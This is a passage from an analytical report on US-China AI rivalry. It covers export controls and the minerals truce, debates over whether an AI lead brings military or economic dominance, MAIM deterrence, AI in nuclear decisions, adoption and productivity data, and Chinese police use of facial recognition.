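China also controls chokepoints, and it has used them in response to American chip rules. In December 2024, after the Biden administration widened its restrictions, Beijing banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in semiconductors and military equipment. In April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs, it began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, and that October it announced much broader rare-earth rules. China produces 99% of the world's primary gallium and about 80% of its natural graphite,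 according to American government estimates reported in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026).

The pressure worked, and the United States suspended its Affiliates Rule for a year as part of a truce that Trump and Xi agreed on in Busan at the end of October 2025. The rule, only weeks old, had extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed organisations. Under the truce, both sides lowered or paused tariffs and export restrictions. By the American account, described in Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025), China was also to issue general licences for rare earths and other minerals to American users and their suppliers.

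Reports give different expiry dates for the truce because its parts run on separate clocks, and the two governments have since extended several of them:

| Part of the truce | First expiry date | Current expiry date |
|---|---|---|
| The trade truce as a whole | 10 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
| China's pause on its October 2025 rare-earth rules | November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
| China's pause on its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony | 27 November 2026 | 27 January 2027 |

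Bessent announced the main extension of the trade truce on 23 September, according to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). In VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund pointed out that China's general licensing system and its ban on supplying the American military both stay in force throughout. Beijing can therefore slow shipments to an American factory without formally ending the truce.

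On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry also proposed export controls on AI itself, covering 23 technologies, including some models, agents and computing clusters. A company would need a licence to install a restricted model on servers abroad, but not to let foreigners use it through a website or app, AsiaOne reported. The draft exempts technology that is already public, so countries that have downloaded Chinese open-weight models can keep them. New open-source exports would go through simplified licensing, which would still give officials a say over what Chinese companies publish.

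The truce makes it riskier for Washington to tighten chip controls. China's commerce ministry said the November rule broke understandings between the two presidents, and threatened countermeasures. But Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, has said the administration will go further if it confirms that some of the most advanced chips have reached China. The Shenzhen summit produced no further extension. On 25 November, less than seven weeks before the truce is due to end, Washington announced plans for new tariffs, including one of 20% on Chinese goods.

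## Whether an AI lead would bring military dominance

When Washington restricted chip sales to China in October 2022, officials said they wanted to hold back China's military modernisation. They were relying on the modest claim that AI helps armed forces do better what they already do, such as finding targets, flying drones, breaking into networks and planning operations. Aschenbrenner and others make a stronger claim, that a lead in AI could bring a decisive strategic advantage, meaning one so large that its holder could impose its will on every rival. Tenders, patents and official strategies offer some evidence for the modest claim. The stronger claim is a forecast, best judged by looking at what would have to happen for it to come true.

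### What the two militaries have bought

According to the Department of Defense's annual report to Congress, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), the People's Liberation Army (PLA) invested during 2024 in AI for drones and other unmanned systems, intelligence analysis, help with command decisions, cyber operations and information campaigns. Chinese strategists expect the next revolution in warfare to be "intelligentized", with AI in every part of the force, but the PLA was still working out its doctrine for such a war. The Pentagon may have an incentive to emphasize the threat because it has to justify its budget, and this evidence is now two years old.

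Reuters journalists found more detail on the Chinese military's use of AI in hundreds of Chinese research papers, patents and purchasing records in 2025. About a dozen tenders from PLA-linked bodies that year named DeepSeek's models, and one named Alibaba's Qwen, according to tportal's *Kina razvija brutalno oružje*, a Croatian account of the investigation. An earlier tender was for robot dogs that would scout in packs and look for explosives. According to The Decoder, researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed that their DeepSeek-based system could work through 10,000 combat scenarios in 48 seconds, a job that would take human planners 48 hours. The resulting plans may still have been poor, since these figures measure only speed.

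Tenders and patents show what China's army wants and what inventors have proposed, but not whether the systems are in use. HotNews.ro's *Câini roboți și roiuri de drone cu inteligență artificială* reported that the extent of their deployment is a state secret, and that Reuters could not establish whether the makers had built every product. The state arms maker Norinco has, however, shown a vehicle that runs on DeepSeek and can carry out combat support by itself at 50 kilometres an hour.

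Chinese military researchers have also used American models. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents that discuss the practice. In one case, a military intelligence and cyber unit wanted help with sensitive source code but could not trust an outside model with secrets. Its researchers had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise software code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries and ran it inside military networks, according to NDTV's *Chinese Researchers Used OpenAI, Anthropic Models To Train Domestic AI*. They published the work in 2025, when GPT-3.5 was nearly three years old. An army can evidently get some use from AI far behind the frontier, so a gap of several months between American and Chinese models may matter little for such work.

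The United States publishes more about its plans, though not much about results. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon (which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War), ordered it to become an "AI-first" fighting force. He set up seven "Pace-Setting Projects" and demanded wider access to data and more computing power, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). The projects include AI-powered swarms, software agents that help manage battles, and GenAI.mil, a platform that gives staff access to commercial models (Department of War, *Release of the War Department's AI Acceleration Strategy*). In the strategy itself, the Department of War (2026) lists two decades of combat and intelligence data among its advantages and says no other military can replicate that data.

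The US military already uses the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sensors to pick out objects in real time, according to the Pentagon's AI office, the CDAO. But Annett and Giordano note in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that the Pentagon's research chief, Emil Michael, has complained that the department historically deployed too little AI. American companies have had the best models for years, but the US military has been slow to use them.

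Spending figures are of limited help because nobody outside the Chinese government knows how much the PLA spends on AI. In December 2026 a Washington consultancy concluded that China's annual spending on all military equipment had overtaken America's, according to CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says*. Most of that money buys things like ships and missiles, but it also gives China more equipment to put AI into.

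### What better targeting would change

In Perry World House's essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the Stanford political scientist James Fearon accepts that a lead in AI could bring some military advantage. Early use of drones helped Azerbaijan conquer the disputed region of Nagorno-Karabakh and helped Ukraine hold back Russia. Fearon expects AI to matter most in targeting and in hacking military systems. If China had a clear lead in targeting, it might open an attack on Taiwan by destroying American ships and bases in the Western Pacific, which are already vulnerable to its missiles.

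Fearon also expects the other side to adapt by moving and hiding its launchers. He guesses that AI would favour defenders once both sides had it, because attackers have to cross ground where sensors can see them. Constant hacking might even discourage war a little, since no general could be sure that a complicated attack would work. If one side cleared its own systems of intruders while shutting down the other's communications, that could greatly help it attack for a while, but Fearon does not know whether this is realistic.

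Military dominance also depends on weapons production. Fearon suggests that the biggest military gains may go to whichever country uses AI to make its arms industry far more efficient. China starts with an advantage because it almost completely dominates drone production. The United States might use AI to design a better drone while China produced many times more adequate ones.

### The route to a decisive advantage

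People who expect a decisive advantage usually have a sequence like this in mind:

1. AI takes over AI research, so the leader's models improve faster and faster.
2. Those models design weapons, sensors and cyberattacks that the rival cannot match.
3. Factories build the weapons, and soldiers learn to use them, before the rival catches up.
4. The weapons destroy or block the rival's nuclear forces, so it can no longer retaliate.
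5. The rival has to accept the leader's terms.

Rendall and colleagues think AI may already be speeding up its own development, because programs that write code now do so much of the engineering. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, more than half thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

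Some arguments that an AI lead would bring military dominance do not depend on industrial production. *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point, suggests that superintelligence itself might be the "wonder weapon", able to get past any cyber defence and disable an enemy's command systems. The essay quotes a comparison of the sole owner of superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. But besides better technology, Cortés had tens of thousands of local allies, and smallpox killed much of the Aztec capital's population.

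Where factories are needed, they limit how much a lead is worth. Suppose AI made research ten times faster. Epoch AI's average gap of seven months between American and Chinese models would then be worth 70 months, or nearly six years, of research at the old pace. Now suppose that a new weapon used to take ten years, of which four went on research and six on testing, production and training. If AI speeds up only the research, the weapon takes:

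4 ÷ 10 + 6 = 6.4 years

The whole process is about 1.6 times faster, not ten times, so the seven-month lead is worth about 11 months. Aschenbrenner estimates that the technological gap in the Gulf War was 20 to 30 years. He would object that the lead could be two years or more, and that robots would speed up the factories too. If everything ran ten times faster, a two-year lead would be worth 20 years.

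Fearon doubts that better designs would be enough to bring military dominance. Turning a brilliant design into a working force takes thousands of decisions by people who want different things and hide information from one another, and a better design does not remove those conflicts. Neither the US nor the Chinese military currently looks unusually quick to adapt. Michael's complaint suggests this about the Pentagon, and Xi has been purging senior PLA commanders.

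### Stealing and copying the lead

A lead is also worth less if the rival can steal the technology behind it. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, notes in the same Perry World House collection that OpenAI was reportedly hacked in 2023, and that Anthropic did not claim until 2025 to have protected its systems against sophisticated non-state attackers. A determined intelligence service is harder to stop. The Department of Defense reports that Chinese intelligence sought American AI technology in 2024, working through private companies and individuals to hide the government's role.

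If China stole a finished model's parameters, it could close a gap of many months in a day, but it would still need chips to run the model. China has added about a seventh as much AI computing power as the United States since 2022, so it could run roughly one copy for every seven in America. This matters if the advantage comes from millions of automated researchers working at once. After the theft, China would probably still be behind, but not by the huge margin that a decisive advantage requires.

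### Whether nuclear forces would survive

Even if the leader kept its secrets and built its weapons in time, it would still face its rival's nuclear missiles, and Fearon thinks the strong claim fails for this reason. Before nuclear weapons, a country had to defeat an enemy's army to destroy the cities behind it. A nuclear-armed state can destroy cities even while its army is losing. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but nobody can safely invade it. The United States has thousands more warheads but has not been able to make North Korea stop building its own.

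Fearon compares a conflict between non-nuclear states to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win. He compares a conflict between nuclear states to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. A weaker country can outbid a stronger one if it cares more about the outcome.

To escape from this, the leader would need either a first strike that destroyed all of its rival's weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. A first strike would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at almost the same moment. Thousands of things would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse it. If an attack had 1,000 independent steps, each 99.9% reliable, the chance that all of them worked would be:

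0.999^1,000 ≈ 0.37

In practice, the steps would not be independent, and an attacker could aim several weapons at each target. But a single hidden fault could make many weapons fail together. Even a strike that destroyed 99% of China's nuclear warheads might not be enough, because China has more than 600 and about six would survive.

The defender could also make the job harder by building decoys, or by sending missile submarines into large lakes, out of reach of submarine hunters. Its generals could choose between plans by tossing a coin in a closed room, so that no computer outside could predict their choice. Cyberattacks on command systems would probably have only temporary effects, and a careful state could separate those systems from outside networks and keep codes on paper.

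Missile defence faces similar problems. Hypersonic missiles can change course in flight, and decoys multiply the number of objects to track. A country that expected its enemy to shoot down its missiles could smuggle in small bombs instead. Russia has already developed a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences.

Fearon concedes that AI capable of controlling people's minds would defeat all of this. Rendall and colleagues go further, arguing that if superintelligence is as far beyond people as people are beyond gorillas, human guesses about its limits are unreliable. They add that a threat is not improbable just because it is hard to imagine. Fearon answers that if AI could do anything physics allows, racing to build it would still make no sense, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with such power.

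Fearon's argument is more convincing for any AI whose abilities people can still reason about, which probably includes systems much better than today's. Nobody has evidence either way about a godlike machine, but a government that races in the hope of building one is taking a very large gamble. His argument also applies only to countries with nuclear weapons. Taiwan has none, and neither do most of the middle powers that want to avoid depending on either side. An AI lead far too small to disarm China or the United States could still be decisive against these countries.

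### Attacking before a rival wins

Even if Fearon is right, leaders may not believe him, and their fear could be dangerous. Rendall and colleagues note that states have started wars to stop a rival from overtaking them. AI makes it harder to tell when a rival is doing so, because nobody can count AI ability the way satellites can count missiles. A country also may not know that its enemy has already broken into its networks. Both sides could then enter a war expecting to win.

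China has more reason to worry about a first strike, because its arsenal is much smaller than America's. General James Adams, head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, told Congress in April 2026 that China would add about 400 warheads over five years (The Washington Times, 2026). China's build-up began before the current AI boom, but it is the kind of response that Fearon predicts, and it could alarm Washington in turn.

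It is doubtful that either country would attack the other over AI, because superintelligence is still theoretical and most leaders would find it hard to justify bombing a nuclear power over computer research. Rendall and colleagues think this might change if one side's AI were visibly improving at enormous speed. The United States has accepted a serious risk of nuclear war before, during the Cuban missile crisis. Brundage adds that the Cold War rivals had decades to develop deterrence and ways to communicate, whereas AI might change the balance within months.

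Data centres are already targets in ordinary wars. Clancy and Naugle write that on 1 March 2026 Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from an intercepted drone damaged a third in Bahrain. The attacks caused outages across the region. A month later Iran named Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and other American companies as possible targets and threatened to destroy Stargate, a $30 billion data centre in the Emirates, but it did not carry out those threats.

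The attacks showed that a fairly cheap weapon can stop a very expensive data centre from working. They are much weaker evidence about a war between the United States and China, whose largest data centres are deep inside their own territory. Data centres in the Gulf, including those American companies will run in Qatar, are within Iran's reach. Clancy and Naugle add that an enemy could do without drones and instead try to inflame local opposition to data centres, or to the power and water projects they depend on.

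### Taiwan

An American lead in AI depends on chip factories in Taiwan, about 100 miles from the Chinese coast. Beijing claimed Taiwan long before there was demand for AI chips, but AI may make a war over the island more likely or harder to contain.

The Department of Defense believes that China expects to be able to fight and win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027. It lists an invasion, a missile bombardment and possibly a blockade as China's options. The date falls within the years that Amodei considers critical for building powerful AI, so a crisis over Taiwan and a sudden advance in AI could happen at the same time. China might not use that ability, however. Adams testified that the costs and risks of forcing unification probably still outweighed the benefits for Beijing.

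China would gain little by capturing TSMC's plants, which need foreign machines, materials and engineers to keep running. However, a war or blockade that stopped them would hurt America badly, because it receives most of the world's new AI computing power. America's existing chips would keep working, but its lead in computing would grow much more slowly. China would lose less, because American export controls already keep it from buying TSMC's best chips. Those controls may therefore have weakened one of Beijing's reasons to leave the plants undisturbed. This is an inference, and no public evidence shows that Chinese leaders reason this way. Still, if they feared an American breakthrough, they might see stopping Taiwan's chip production as the obvious way to interrupt it.

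### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose using the fear of a rival's breakthrough to create stability. They call their idea mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, a counterpart to mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither side would launch nuclear weapons because both would die.

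Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, like Katzke and Futerman, expect a state to sabotage a rival's bid for superintelligence rather than risk its own survival. The state might begin by spying, then corrupt the model's training, then launch cyberattacks on power supplies, and finally bomb the data centres. If each side expected this, neither would make the attempt. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They think it already describes the position of the great powers, and that governments should make it safer by explaining how they would escalate and by building data centres far from cities.

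| | Mutual assured destruction | Mutual assured AI malfunction |
|---|---|---|
| What it should prevent | A nuclear attack | One state's bid for superintelligence |
| When the other side responds | After the attack begins | Before the project succeeds |
| Response | Destroying the attacker's cities | Sabotage, and bombing as a last resort |
| Sign that it is time to respond | A missile launch, which satellites can see | None that both sides recognise |

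Critics have disputed nearly every part of the idea. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND Corporation researcher, argues that the threat is not credible because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Spies probably would not know enough about a rival's progress to justify starting a war. There is also no obvious moment to strike, since models improve gradually and a company can present each one as an ordinary product.

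MAIM also depends on what Chinese leaders believe. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, which reviews the arguments for and against this kind of deterrence, examines the premise that China would expect near-total disempowerment if America alone had superintelligence, meaning that the Communist Party would lose power or China would no longer be a great power. Published Chinese policy gives little sign of this fear. Leaders who mainly want AI in factories and public services have little reason to risk a war over an American training run.

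Hidden sabotage is a more believable threat than bombing. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges without starting a war, and a similar attack might ruin months of AI training. But it would only delay the project, and a company that discovered it would probably tighten its security and continue. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) works best as a warning that a race for superintelligence invites attack. It is a weaker plan for keeping the peace, because leaders would have to guess when to strike, and a wrong guess could start a nuclear war.

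### AI in nuclear decisions

The gravest mistake would be an unintended nuclear launch. The Soviet Union built a system, known in the West as the "dead hand", to help launch a retaliatory strike if an attack killed its leaders. Rendall and colleagues worry that a weaker nuclear state, afraid of losing its weapons in a first strike, might automate more of the decision to launch. A computer would not panic, so it might sometimes judge better than a frightened president. But it might also miss things that are obvious to people, and an enemy could feed it misleading data.

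In 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but AI can still shape that decision by sorting satellite images, estimating whether an attack is under way, and ranking possible responses. A president with a few minutes to act and one machine-written summary to read would formally control the launch but might have little real choice.

Conventional forces could also draw leaders into such a crisis. Brundage compares the danger to the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading helped cause a sudden plunge in American share prices. In a "flash war", the two sides' automatic defences would react to each other in a rapid escalation before any person understood what was happening. Brundage warns that a hotline might be too slow to stop it unless governments had prepared. They would need to agree in advance which systems must wait for a human order,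 and how an officer on one side could recognise a malfunction on the other.

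## Whether an AI lead would bring economic dominance

Fearon guesses that AI will most help whichever country makes weapons efficiently. If he is right, the strength of a country's whole economy matters more than its laboratories. Scholars who study how one power overtakes another have long disagreed about how new technology helps a country pull ahead. Many think the country has to invent something important and dominate the industry around it. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks it has to use the invention more widely than other countries do, whoever invented it.

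### Inventing and spreading

Leading-sector theorists observe that in any period a few new industries grow much faster than the rest, as textiles did in Britain's industrial revolution and chemicals did a century later. A country that dominates such an industry can charge high prices until foreigners learn to compete, and spend the profits on the next invention. If AI works like this, Washington should fund the best laboratories and stop their methods from leaking, which is roughly the reasoning behind the chip controls.

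Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that this reasoning fails for general-purpose technologies, such as steam power, electricity and computers. These keep improving, have uses in most industries and make other inventions more valuable. The gains arrive slowly, often decades after the invention, because companies have to reorganise their work around it. Countries with many ordinary engineers can do this faster than countries with a few brilliant ones. Ding therefore looks at "skill infrastructure", the schools and courses that train those engineers.

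He tests the idea on three industrial revolutions. He argues that Britain led the first because machinery spread through many trades, helped by evening classes at mechanics' institutes. In the late nineteenth century German chemists made the famous discoveries, but the United States overtook Britain by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts. In the 1980s Japanese companies dominated consumer electronics, and leading-sector theorists would have expected Japan to overtake the United States. Instead, computers spread much further through the American economy, where universities were producing many computer science graduates, and American productivity boomed in the 1990s.

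Ding thinks the United States is also better placed to spread AI, because it has more software engineers in more kinds of company. He argued in a 2023 paper, summarised by Lawfare, that China is much worse at spreading technology than most accounts suggest. On this view, American officials who worry mainly about leaks are protecting the wrong thing. Ding particularly criticises turning away Chinese students, who add to the supply of AI engineers in America.

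### Objections to the history

*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) contains four reviews of the book and Ding's reply. David Kang, a specialist in East Asia, argues more simply that Japan failed because it had far fewer people than the United States and its governments then avoided economic reform for thirty years. China has four times America's population, so it could match American output with a quarter of the output per person.

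Ding replies that Japan came closer than China has, since its economy reached 71% of the size of America's in the early 1990s and China's is now at about 65%. He also objects to relying on population size, because a large poor population consumes much of what it produces. But by then Japan was nearly as rich per person as the United States and had little left to copy. China's output per person is only about a sixth of America's (65% ÷ 4 ≈ 16%), so it can keep growing for a long time by adopting existing technology and methods, with or without AI.

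Daniel Drezner, who teaches international politics at Tufts University, objects that Ding's theory explains the past better than it guides anyone now. Nobody can be sure which technologies will prove general-purpose, and few politicians will act on a problem that takes decades to appear. Ding answers that researchers can get some warning by counting how many kinds of patent borrow a technology's vocabulary. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen add that Ding tends to recognise good training systems by their good results, which is a weakness when there are only three revolutions to explain. Ding's statistical chapter covers many more countries, but it tests whether training goes with wider use of computers, not whether wider use changes which power leads.

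### What a point of growth is worth

Both theories hold only if an AI lead makes one economy grow faster than the other, and how much faster matters a great deal. An economy that grows one percentage point faster every year is about 10% larger after ten years than it would have been (1.01^10 ≈ 1.10) and about 22% larger after twenty (1.01^20 ≈ 1.22). The table starts with China's economy at 65% of the size of America's and assumes that, apart from AI's effect, the two grow at the same rate.

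| Extra growth a year | Larger after 10 years | Larger after 20 years | China's size relative to America's after 20 years, if America has the extra growth | Years for China to draw level, if China has it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 5% | 10% | 59% | 86 |
| 1 point | 10% | 22% | 53% | 43 |
| 2 points | 22% | 49% | 44% | 22 |
| 5 points | 63% | 165% | 25% | 9 |

If America's economy grew one percentage point a year faster than China's for two decades, China would still be a very large rival. A five-point advantage over the same period would leave China with a quarter of America's output, which is closer to what people mean by dominance. The comparison also depends on exchange rates. Adjusted for China's lower prices, its economy is already bigger than America's, yet that has not made China the leading power.

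### Who uses AI

Victor Seow, a historian at Harvard and another of Ding's reviewers, asks what counts as successful use of a technology, and by whose measure. The question matters because estimates of AI use vary widely with what is measured. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 17% and 20% of American firms used AI from December 2025 to May 2026. The share was 37% among firms with at least 250 employees and around 14% in retail. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) shows that weighting firms by number of employees raises the overall figure from 18% to 32%. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, cites a survey of individuals in which about 41% used generative AI for work. In NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, 78% of American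 firms reported some use.

Part of the spread comes from how the question was worded. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI "in producing goods or services", and that month Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* put the employment-weighted share at 11% and falling. The bureau then began asking about use in "any business function". The 32% figure comes from the weeks after that change, so it does not mean that firms' use of AI tripled.

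Chinese figures vary even more. China's planning agency claims that AI has reached more than 80% of key industries, according to Global Times' *China’s high AI penetration offers a new perspective on global industrial cooperation*. The newspaper's example is a dental company that cut the wait for a false tooth from a week to about a day, largely through 3D printing. In Global Times' *China's core AI industry exceeds 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026), an industry ministry official put adoption among larger manufacturers at just over 30%. Only 10.6% of large manufacturers use large models, the kind behind chatbots, according to a Chinese report described in Exame's *Um terço das áreas prioritárias da indústria chinesa já adota inteligência artificial* (2026).

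Outsiders disagree about which country uses AI more. The Wire China (2026) found that adoption early in the year was significantly lower in China than in the United States, while Fortune (2026) reported in May that Chinese people and businesses had taken up AI rapidly in almost every field. China Innovation Watch puts generative AI use at 42.8% in China and 54.6% in the United States. The Chinese figure covers the whole population, including small children, while the American one covers only adults under 65, so the true gap is probably smaller. This evidence supports neither the common belief that China is far ahead in using AI nor Ding's stronger claim that it is far behind.

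### Productivity so far

American output per hour rose 3.2% in 2024 and 2.3% in 2025, according to revised official figures in Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026). It rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026), whose headline figure is one quarter's growth at an annual rate. Productivity growth slowed while more firms were adopting AI. Single-quarter figures are a poor guide. For example, the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put second-quarter growth at 1.4%, which the bureau later raised to 2.1%.

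The longer trend looks better, with productivity growing by 2.2% a year since late 2019, against 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019. If AI had caused all of that 0.7-point difference and the faster growth lasted ten years, the American economy would be about 7% larger than it would otherwise have been. But the faster growth began three years before ChatGPT's release, so something else must explain a good part of it.

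Executives have seen little effect on productivity so far. In the NBER survey, 89% reported no change over the previous three years, and the average gain was 0.29%, according to the Japanese technology site @IT. American executives expected a gain of 2.3% over the next three years, or about 0.8% a year. Executives may not be the best judges, since those surveyed used AI for about an hour and a half a week on average and 28% never used it.

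Chinese companies have the same trouble. Accenture found that 46% of them used generative AI across their operations but only 9% got significant value from AI (Yicai, *Fewer Than One in 10 Chinese Firms Translate AI Adoption Into Productivity*, July 2025). McKinsey's head in China told Caixin Global (2026) that Chinese firms were the most active in adopting AI but struggled to turn it into business value. Both consultancies sell advice on getting value from AI, so they have a commercial interest in such findings.

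Ding would expect small effects at this stage. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and a productivity boom followed about a decade later.

### Wages and jobs

A country can become richer while many of its people do not, and those people can make it harder to use AI. Workers' share of American output fell to 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The share was falling long before generative AI, so AI cannot be the main cause, but software that replaces paid work would lower it further.

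Executives in the four-country survey expected AI to cut their workforces by 0.7% over three years, or about 1.75 million jobs, with a cut of 1.2% in the United States. American employees who answered the same questions expected a rise of 0.5%. So far there are few signs of either change. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) describes a survey of 2,473 businesses that had been through a Goldman Sachs training programme. Of those using AI, 84% had not changed their number of staff because of it, 6% had cut jobs and 5% had added some. The respondents are probably keener on AI than most, since they sought out business training.

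Drezner faults Ding for leaving out this kind of politics, since any surge in productivity leaves some people worse off, and they will resist it. American voters can elect politicians who restrict AI. China's government can override objections more easily, but households worried about their jobs already spend less than it wants, and layoffs would make them spend even less. Ding concedes that his preferred policies are at a political disadvantage. Wider training gives many people a small benefit, whereas the few companies in a leading industry gain enough from government support to lobby for it.

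### Whether the investment pays

America's bet on the most capable models costs much more than China's bet on wide use. In *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), JPMorganChase puts American firms' AI spending at $490 billion in 2025 and calls the country's advantage in capital "overwhelming". But it finds that the productivity gains needed to justify the spending have not appeared in the economy as a whole.

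Late in 2025 Mint reported an estimate that technology companies would spend $5 trillion on AI infrastructure by 2030 and would need about $650 billion a year in AI revenue to make it worthwhile. Revenue at the time was about $50 billion. To grow thirteenfold in five years it would have to rise by about 67% every year:

13^(1/5) ≈ 1.67

Revenue of $650 billion is possible for a technology this popular, and is only about 2% of American GDP. But it is a lot to collect if good models are available almost free.

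If investments in AI do not pay off, shareholders will lose more than the United States as a whole. After the telecoms crash of 2001, the cables laid by bankrupt companies kept working, and later internet companies used them cheaply. Data centres would leave less behind, because their chips lose most of their value within a few years, though the buildings and power connections would last. The greater danger is a recession. JPMorganChase notes that a handful of AI companies have become large enough for their health to affect the whole economy. China has less to lose, because it spent about a tenth as much as the United States on data centres in 2025.

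### If models become cheap

Suppose a model saves a German manufacturer $100. If only one American company has such a model, it might charge $30, leaving the manufacturer $70. If a Chinese open-weight model does the job equally well for $2, the manufacturer keeps $98. Leading-sector theorists' case for dominance depends on the American company being able to keep charging the higher price. It can do so only while nobody else has a comparable model, which on recent evidence means well under a year.

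American companies could still profit from cheap models. Customers will pay for the best model for their hardest work, and lower prices increase the use of AI, which brings business to Nvidia and to American cloud and software companies. The companies most exposed to falling prices are those whose main product is the model, such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

China hopes to earn its share of the gains from AI by using it in machines. Its factories installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than half the world's total, against about 34,000 in the United States. *Two Loops* (2026), a report by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, argues that open models make it cheap to put AI into factories, warehouses and robots, where it collects data about the physical world. That data should then improve the models, and an American company with few factories to learn from would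 find it hard to keep up. The same commission called for a Manhattan Project for AGI in 2024.

China's strategy depends on foreign buyers. Rhodium Group warns that if rich countries shut out Chinese connected devices on security grounds, China could be left with more factories than it can use. China could also repeat the mistake Ding sees in Japan, which he says fell short partly because computers did not change its services enough. In America, AI has spread fastest in services. In May 2026 about 40% of firms in the information sector used it, along with 34% in finance and insurance. A country that used AI in all its factories but few of its offices might miss much of the economic gain.

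### If AI does the research

Ding's theory depends on technology spreading slowly because people have to learn to use it. Wei and Solingen ask whether AI is a special case, since it replaces workers and can copy itself. A company that wants another AI engineer can start another copy without a university having to train one. If so, computing power would matter more than skill infrastructure, and the United States has most of the world's new computing power.

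People who expect much faster growth take this further. The number of human researchers grows slowly, and new ideas get harder to find. If AI can do the research, the number of researchers grows as fast as the supply of chips, and the runaway advantage that Amodei expects in AI could spread to the whole economy. The first country where this happened could move from the top row of the table to the bottom row, or beyond the range it covers.

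The main objection is that growth is held back by whatever AI cannot do. Suppose the economy needs every kind of work in fixed proportions, and AI takes over a share *s* of it at no cost. If the people it replaces all move to the remaining work, output can rise at most to:

1 ÷ (1 − *s*)

When *s* is one half, output doubles. That adds about 3.5 percentage points to annual growth if it happens over twenty years, and about 15 if it happens over five. When *s* is nine tenths, output rises tenfold. A growth explosion therefore requires AI and robots to quickly take over nearly everything, including building houses, running drug trials and caring for the sick. Real economies are more flexible than this, because people buy more of what becomes cheap, but they still need the rest.

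If Ding is right, productivity growth should rise by perhaps a percentage point and stay there, and a country that uses last year's models effectively should do about as well as the one that made them. If automated research is the stronger force, growth should keep speeding up from year to year, including in construction and medicine, and the leading country's models should pull further ahead. American productivity growth has slowed since 2024, and Chinese models have stayed within about a year of American ones, which fits Ding's account better. But growth from research that builds on itself would also look slow at first, so a few more years of ordinary growth figures would not rule it out.

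## Whether Chinese AI spreads repression

Chinese police use AI to watch the population, Chinese companies sell similar systems to foreign governments, and Chinese developers give away language models that follow the Communist Party's censorship rules. Advocates of American leadership often cite this as a reason to keep China behind. There is good evidence of how the state uses AI inside China, but less evidence of how much of that control reaches other countries.

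### What police AI does in China

Police buy facial recognition to catch thieves and direct traffic as well as to stop protests, so a purchase alone doesn't prove repression. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) tested whether Chinese police bought the technology in response to unrest. The study matched 9,267 protests, demands and threats in news reports from 2014 to 2020 to government contracts by place and date. About 28,000 of the contracts were between public security bodies, such as local police, and makers of facial-recognition AI.

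When a prefecture (a city and its surrounding area) had more unrest, its police bought more facial recognition in the next three months. A one-standard-deviation rise in unrest was associated with a rise in purchases of about 0.20 standard deviations (a measure of how much something typically varies). Purchases had barely risen before the unrest, so the police seem to have been reacting to it.

Whether the purchases worked is harder to test. Police buy the most AI where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison would make AI look like a cause of protest. The four economists used the weather to get round this, since it affects whether people take to the streets and police purchases cannot change it. They worked out which local conditions tended to go with unrest, especially on days when people were protesting elsewhere in China, and compared prefectures whose police owned more and less AI.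 With an average amount of police AI, a one-standard-deviation shift towards protest-friendly weather raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. Each extra standard deviation of police AI took off 0.23:

0.23 ÷ 0.92 = 25%

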